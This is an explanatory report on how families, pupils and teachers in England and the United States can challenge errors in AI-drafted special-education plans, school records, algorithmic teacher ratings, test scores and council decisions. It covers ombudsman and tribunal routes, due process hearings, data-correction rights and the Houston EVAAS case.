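In England, section F of an EHCP lists the help a child must get, and the Children and Families Act 2014 requires the council to secure it. When a chatbot changes 45 minutes of therapy a week to "regular" therapy, the family has almost nothing to enforce. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman handles complaints about English councils. Its *Investigation into complaints about Buckinghamshire Council* (2026) explains that a council cannot delegate this duty, so it remains liable if it hires someone else to provide the help and they fail.

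Buckinghamshire Council had hired a health service to provide therapy, but two brothers missed much of the therapy in their plans. The younger boy's plan included nine hours a year of direct work with a speech therapist, but in 2023–24 he had four online sessions. The older boy's case is closer to a drafting error. The council believed that he had not needed speech therapy since 2022 and that it should have taken the therapy out of his plan. The ombudsman still found the council at fault for not providing it. If a chatbot copied another child's therapy into a plan, the council would probably have to provide that too until it formally amended the plan.

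English councils still have strong reasons to want faster drafting. Schools Week reports that 718,800 children and young people had an EHCP in January 2026, 12.5% more than a year earlier and the largest rise since these plans began in 2014. Councils issued only 46.1% of new plans within the legal limit of 20 weeks, the lowest share on record. Imosphere's *Choosing AI for EHCP work* (2026), which advises councils, uses the same figures to explain why a tool that produces a draft in minutes appeals to them. Imosphere sells such a tool, but its explanation is plausible.

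### Complaints and hearings in the United States

An American parent who finds an error can file a complaint with the state education department for free. She must allege that the district broke special-education law within the past year, and the state normally has 60 days to decide. This works well when an investigator can settle the matter from documents. If the team agreed on 60 minutes of therapy a week and the AI-drafted IEP says 30, the investigator can compare the IEP with the meeting notes and order the district to correct the plan and make up the missed therapy.

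A parent who disagrees with the school about what the child needs can ask for a due process hearing, which is more like a trial. She generally has two years to file, and in most states she has to prove her case. The questions in the Virginia Department of Education's *Hearing Officer Decisions 2025-2026* include whether three years of IEPs met a pupil's needs and whether the district should repay the parent for a private residential school. In a Hawaii State Department of Education case, the family alleged that the department had not carried out the IEP at all.

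Hearing officers decide mainly whether the child received an appropriate education. A procedural mistake counts only if it deprived the child of educational benefits, impeded her right to that education or significantly impeded her parents' part in the decision. A parent therefore won't win just by proving that a chatbot wrote the plan, and she doesn't need to prove it if she can show that the goals were wrong for her daughter.

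AI drafting may matter more to a claim of predetermination, which is a claim that staff had settled the plan before they met the parents. A district is allowed to bring a draft to the meeting, but if staff arrive with a complete AI-written plan and change nothing after the parents object, the saved draft would be useful evidence. In a case that the Florida Department of Education published, the school board filed more than 80 pages of exhibits to get such a claim dismissed before the hearing, but the judge refused. Two days of hearings in December 2025 were not enough, so the parties needed two more dates.

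A hearing can be quick. In the Nevada Department of Education's *Findings of Facts, Conclusions of Law and Decision and Order* (2025), a father without a lawyer had a decision 74 days after filing. NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) describes a slower case, in which parents filed in October, lost in March and appealed to a federal court in July. An IEP normally lasts a year, so by July most of the year a new plan would have covered had passed.

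Districts often ask hearing officers to defer to the expertise of district staff. In May 2026, a Virginia hearing officer, Polly Chong, found for the parents of a Fairfax County pupil and said that such deference is not automatic, according to *Student Who Uses a Letterboard Wins Rare Due Process Case* (Oettinger, 2026). If other hearing officers take the same approach, a district that says a professional reviewed an AI draft will need to show what that person reviewed. Chong's decision doesn't bind other hearing officers, though, and Oettinger describes the parents' win as rare in the title.

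### The tribunal and the ombudsman in England

Parents in England who think a plan is wrong can appeal for free to the First-tier Tribunal, usually within two months of the council's decision. The tribunal reconsiders the child's needs from the beginning and can order the council to rewrite the plan, so again the parents don't have to show how the error happened.

Browne Jacobson's *SEND Tribunal data released*, a law firm's summary, reports 25,000 appeals about special educational needs and disabilities (SEND) in 2024/25, up from about 7,000 in 2018/19. Parents won most of their case in 99% of the appeals that the tribunal decided, so a family that gets as far as a decision has a very good chance of some correction. The figure doesn't show how many plans are wrong, because parents appeal against only some decisions and many appeals end before a hearing when one side gives way.

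The wait is a bigger problem. The tribunal resolved 20,000 appeals in the year and had 15,000 open in September 2025, according to Educate Magazine's *SEND tribunal statistics hit record high*, which draws on the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2025). At that rate, the open cases alone would take nine months to resolve.

The tribunal is free to use, but families have to pay for any evidence they commission. Local Government Lawyer's *Council criticised for causing mother "avoidable distress"* describes a mother in Essex who commissioned a private psychologist's report after the council missed a deadline. The council first refused to use the report, then reversed its decision two months later. A family that can't afford a private report has to argue from the council's evidence, which is harder if the AI summary left out part of it. Councils spent an estimated £153 million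 defending appeals in 2023/24, according to Birkett Long's *2024 SEND Tribunal data published*.

The ombudsman investigates delays and missing help, free of charge. It can recommend an apology, a payment or a change of procedure. It cannot force a council to comply, though councils almost always do. In Buckinghamshire, the brothers' mother first complained to the council in May 2024, and the council offered her £150. In February 2026 the ombudsman recommended £1,000, which the council agreed to pay. For another child, a council took from June 2025 to March 2026 to issue a plan, which was about five months late. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2026) accepted the council's offer of £100 for each month of delay, so the family would have received roughly £500.

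A family can find that neither body will consider its case. Suppose an AI tool omits a psychologist's recommendation from a plan and the parents notice eight months later, after the deadline for an appeal. They can complain to the ombudsman, but it may not take the complaint further. In *Norfolk County Council (25 020 763)* (2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman did not take further a complaint about the content of a plan because the parent could reasonably have used his right of appeal. The parents in the example would have to ask for an early review or wait for the annual one, which brings a new right of appeal.

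The government's planned reforms may make it harder for families to get an error put right. Schools Week reports that only children with complex needs would have EHCPs, and others would get a new kind of support plan. According to the Law Gazette, the tribunal could still quash a council's decision but could no longer decide which school or other setting will meet a child's needs. Quashing sends the decision back to the council that made the mistake. If that council uses the same tool and summary again, the family may have to challenge the same error again.

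### No published case seems to concern an AI-drafted plan

No tribunal or hearing ruling, state complaint decision or ombudsman decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to deal with an AI-drafted IEP or EHCP. One may exist, because many bodies issue these decisions and not all become public. De Coverley and Hirschmann predicted in July 2025 that challenges to AI-generated EHCPs were inevitable.

Some complaints concern the same kinds of error without mentioning AI. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Ealing (24 010 964)* (2025), a mother complained that the council had left out essential medical information and edited her child's plan incorrectly. The ombudsman found the council at fault. The decision's summary gives no indication that AI was involved, and officials were making such mistakes long before chatbots were available.

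The lack of cases is weak evidence that AI-drafted plans are accurate, because parents often don't know that AI was involved. Mesquite's school district told Education Week that it had sent families no separate notice of its IEP tool, since the tool supported existing administrative work. In the same article, Amelia Vance recommends telling families in advance and letting them opt out. A parent can win a dispute without knowing that AI was involved, but then nobody learns that the tool caused the error, and it may happen to another family.

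Parents use chatbots too, and courts hold them to a strict version of the signature rule. Mondaq's *Why School Leaders Should Warn Parents About Using AI*, written by lawyers who act for schools, explains that people who go to court are responsible for everything they submit, including anything AI wrote. The lawyers say they have had baseless claims struck out and won costs from the parents. It would be hard to defend penalising a parent for citing an invented court case if nobody at the council is accountable for an invented fact in her son's plan.

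### The right to see and correct a record

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records within 45 days of asking. They can ask the school to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement that the school must keep with the record. These rights pass to the pupil at 18.

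Parents can use FERPA to correct a factual error in a school record, but usually not to challenge a judgement. A parent could use it if the school had copied a test score of 71 into the file as 17, but not to argue that an essay deserved five marks instead of three. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals can't sue under FERPA, so a parent whose school ignores the law has to complain to the federal education department.

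Special-education law also gives parents a right to see their child's records before an IEP meeting or hearing. In OSSE's *Hearing Officer Determination*, from the District of Columbia, a mother argued that incomplete access to her child's records had significantly impeded her participation in decisions about the child. The same argument might apply if a district showed parents an AI summary of an assessment but not the assessment itself.

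European law gives a broader right. Under the GDPR and the United Kingdom's version of it, a school must normally answer a request for personal data within a month and correct inaccurate data without undue delay. If Maya's report says she always completes her homework, her parents can point to the four missing pieces and ask for a correction. An opinion is harder to challenge, because a record of what a teacher thought can be accurate even if she was wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but that candidates can't use the right to correction to change their answers after the exam.

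Correcting the record also doesn't reopen a decision based on it. If a placement panel relied on the false homework claim, Maya's parents need to appeal separately against the placement. In England they may also have to deal with a third body, because the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman usually sends complaints about access to data to the ICO.

Parents can often ask to see a saved AI draft that names their child. The draft could show them that "regular" replaced "45 minutes", and when. Deleting drafts after a month may destroy this evidence before anyone suspects an error, so schools should keep them at least until the deadline for an appeal has passed, which could mean two years for an IEP.

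### Houston's teachers and the secret formula

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had more procedural rights than most parents but couldn't use them to check the figures behind their ratings. From 2011 the district rated many of them with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average, and the district divided the result by its margin of statistical error. A teacher who scored below −2 was rated "well below" average. In the main years of the dispute, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

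The district also wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes letters telling four teachers that the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them over their pupils' lack of progress. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014.

The judge, Stephen Smith, began with the US Constitution's rule that a state may not take away someone's property without due process of law. Most of the teachers had contracts, which gave them a property interest in their jobs. Before dismissing such a teacher, a district had to give its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error in them.

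Texas law seemed to give teachers a way to contest their scores. A teacher could have a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present her own evidence. But SAS kept its formulas and software secret from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores and that teachers couldn't reproduce their own. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, though he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could.

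Smith relied on *Banks* (1982), in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. Someone had destroyed the urine samples, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. The appeals court ruled that they had been denied due process, even though they could question the laboratory's director. Similarly, a teacher could read a general description of EVAAS and still be unable to tell whether SAS had calculated her score correctly.

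Correcting a score was no easier. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one result without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change everyone else's rating. A teacher therefore needed all the data to verify her score. She could also lose a great deal over a very small error, because scores of −2.01 and −1.99 fell in different categories.

The district argued that due process didn't entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by making it disclose its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that a public body making such decisions with secret algorithms must drop the policy if it can't provide due process. The ruling is the strongest legal support for the institutional view, because it made the district bear the consequences of choosing the tool.

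The teachers lost their other claims, in which they argued that EVAAS was biased, unstable and too poor a measure of teaching to be rational. Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", as courts in similar cases had held. A district may therefore rate teachers with a crude formula so long as the teachers can check the arithmetic. Smith counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly from the right data, so a teacher could verify her score and still have a rating that was a poor measure of her teaching.

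The case has limits as a precedent. Smith only refused to decide the due process claim in the district's favour before a trial. The trial never took place because the district settled in October 2017, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports. Other courts may find his reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. His reasoning also applies only to people with a recognised property interest, and a court in Tennessee had held that teachers had no such interest in a bonus.

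Under the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the teachers couldn't verify their scores. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston because no contractor would meet the court's standard. The change helped teachers who still worked there, but the lawsuit had not asked for compensation, and the 12 teachers whose cases the union had identified had already resigned, retired or moved to other jobs.

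The due process argument should be easier to meet for generated text than for a score. If a chatbot's summary lists 14 late arrivals for a teacher, the district can give her the attendance log to check the count, without explaining how the language model works. With a score there may be no such log, so the district has to disclose how the score was calculated or stop relying on it.

European law treats trade secrets differently. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This applies only to decisions that come under Article 22, but it lets someone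 independent examine the secret, which nobody could do in Houston.

### Fifty dollars for a second opinion

A Texas family that doubts a STAAR score can request a rescore for $50, and the state waives the fee if the score rises, according to The Blaze. A small fee can be reasonable because it discourages people from challenging every disappointing result, but it also puts the financial risk of checking for the state's mistakes on the family.

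About one request in five raised a score in 2026. If every unsuccessful request had cost $50, the total would have been nearly $2.6 million, or about $190 for each score raised. The Blaze puts the amount from parents at up to $3 million, but that figure leaves out the refunds and the fact that districts sent many of the requests.

Districts are much better placed than parents to use the system, because their staff can compare hundreds of essays and spread the fees across a budget. A parent has one essay and probably hasn't seen how the state scored others like it. If she earns $10 an hour, she has to work five hours to cover a fee she probably won't get back. Two pupils with the same wrong score may end up with different results because only one pupil's district looked for errors. The state's automatic rescoring of essays near a cut-off is fairer in this respect, because no family has to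 pay or even suspect a mistake.

The Houston opinion might not help a pupil who wanted to see how the scoring engine works. She would first have to show that the score threatened an interest the Constitution protects. A diploma is the most promising one, because in *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981) a federal appeals court held that Florida could not withhold diplomas over a test of material that its schools might not have taught. The argument would be much harder to make about one low mark in fourth grade.

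### False evidence behind a decision about a whole community

In England, families who object to a school closure plan can ask the High Court for judicial review. They must apply promptly, and at most three months after the decision. The judge considers whether the council decided lawfully, and leaves it to the council to decide whether the school should close. Families can't take the plan to a special-needs tribunal or use their right to correct personal data, because the plan isn't about one child.

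A false statement in the papers behind a decision isn't enough to win a legal challenge. Suppose an English council merged two schools after reading about the invented 2018 study of 212 merged primaries. A family or school challenging the merger would also have to show that the error met the Court of Appeal's test for when a mistake of fact makes a decision unlawful, set out in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004).

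- The council must have been mistaken about an existing fact, which can include whether certain evidence exists. It was, because there is no such study.
- The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. Here the council could hardly dispute it once nobody could produce the article.
- The challengers must not have caused the mistake, and the parents didn't.
- The mistake must have played a material part in the council's reasoning, though it needn't have been decisive.

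The last condition is the hardest to prove. The parents have a good case if the minutes show that councillors worried about reading scores until an officer cited the study, but probably not if the councillors discussed only the cost of a new roof. Even if the parents prove all four conditions, the judge must normally refuse a remedy if the council would very likely have made much the same decision anyway.

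Parents might do better by challenging the consultation. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a council must tell people enough about a proposal for them to respond intelligently. Residents who spent six weeks arguing against research that didn't exist didn't have that chance. Parents could also rely on *Tameside* (1976), a case about school reorganisation, in which the House of Lords said that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts. A council that never opened its sources would have trouble showing that it took those steps.

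In the United States, the legal tests depend on state law. Courts commonly ask whether a school board acted arbitrarily, and they tend to defer to elected boards. A court would probably have nothing to overturn in a document with no binding effect, such as Alaska's resolution asking for a model policy on phones.

If a parent wins, the council usually has to decide again, and it can lawfully reach the same result with better evidence. A parent who loses will normally have to pay some of the council's legal costs as well as her own. Most families can take that risk only with help from a union, a charity or their neighbours.

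Public pressure is cheaper than a court claim and often much faster. Tromsø stopped its consultation soon after the newspaper's report, long before a court could have heard a case. But the municipality acted by choice. No judge had found that it broke the law, nobody could have made it give reasons for a new plan, and it could have brought back the same closures six months later. In Newfoundland and Scotland, too, the authorities decided for themselves what to withdraw or correct and whom to tell.

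The Houston district said it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and no longer used such scores. Judge Smith let the case continue because a defendant can't defeat a claim just by stopping what it was doing, and the district was still considering whether to use EVAAS again.

Legal remedies help even less if the public sees a plan too late to challenge it. English councils have been writing local SEND reform plans, which ministers must approve before writing off 90% of each council's SEND deficit. *Council SEND reform plans could dodge public scrutiny* (Lucas and Booth) reports that councils had just over three months to submit the plans and could do so without public scrutiny. *The AI-generated Local SEND Reform Plans that will dictate local SEND provision* (Keer, 2026) describes the plans as AI-generated. A false forecast of how many children will need special school places could affect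 families for years, whether or not AI generated the plan. Families who first see the forecast after ministers have approved the plan will have little time to find the error, pay a lawyer and go to court.

| Output | Who is legally answerable | How someone would notice the error | Remedy | Cost to the person challenging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEP (United States) | The school district | A parent compares the plan with assessments and meeting notes | A corrected plan, make-up services or repayment of school fees | A state complaint is free; a hearing may need a lawyer and an expert |
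| EHCP (England) | The council | A parent compares the plan with the professionals' reports, or the help never arrives | The tribunal can order changes; the ombudsman can recommend an apology and payment | No fee for either, but private reports cost money and appeals take months |
| Fact in a pupil's record | The school or district; in Scotland usually the council | A parent asks to see the record | Correction, or in the US at least a statement on file | Usually free |
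| Teacher's rating (Houston) | The district that relied on it | The teacher suspects it but can't reproduce the score | The settlement barred dismissals based on scores that teachers couldn't verify | More than three years of litigation, with a union's backing |
| STAAR score | The state education agency | A teacher or parent thinks the score looks too low | A human rescore, which can only raise it | $50 unless the score rises |
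| Closure plan or other policy | The public body that adopts it | A resident or reporter checks the sources | A court can make the body decide again | Legal fees, and usually some of the other side's costs after a defeat |
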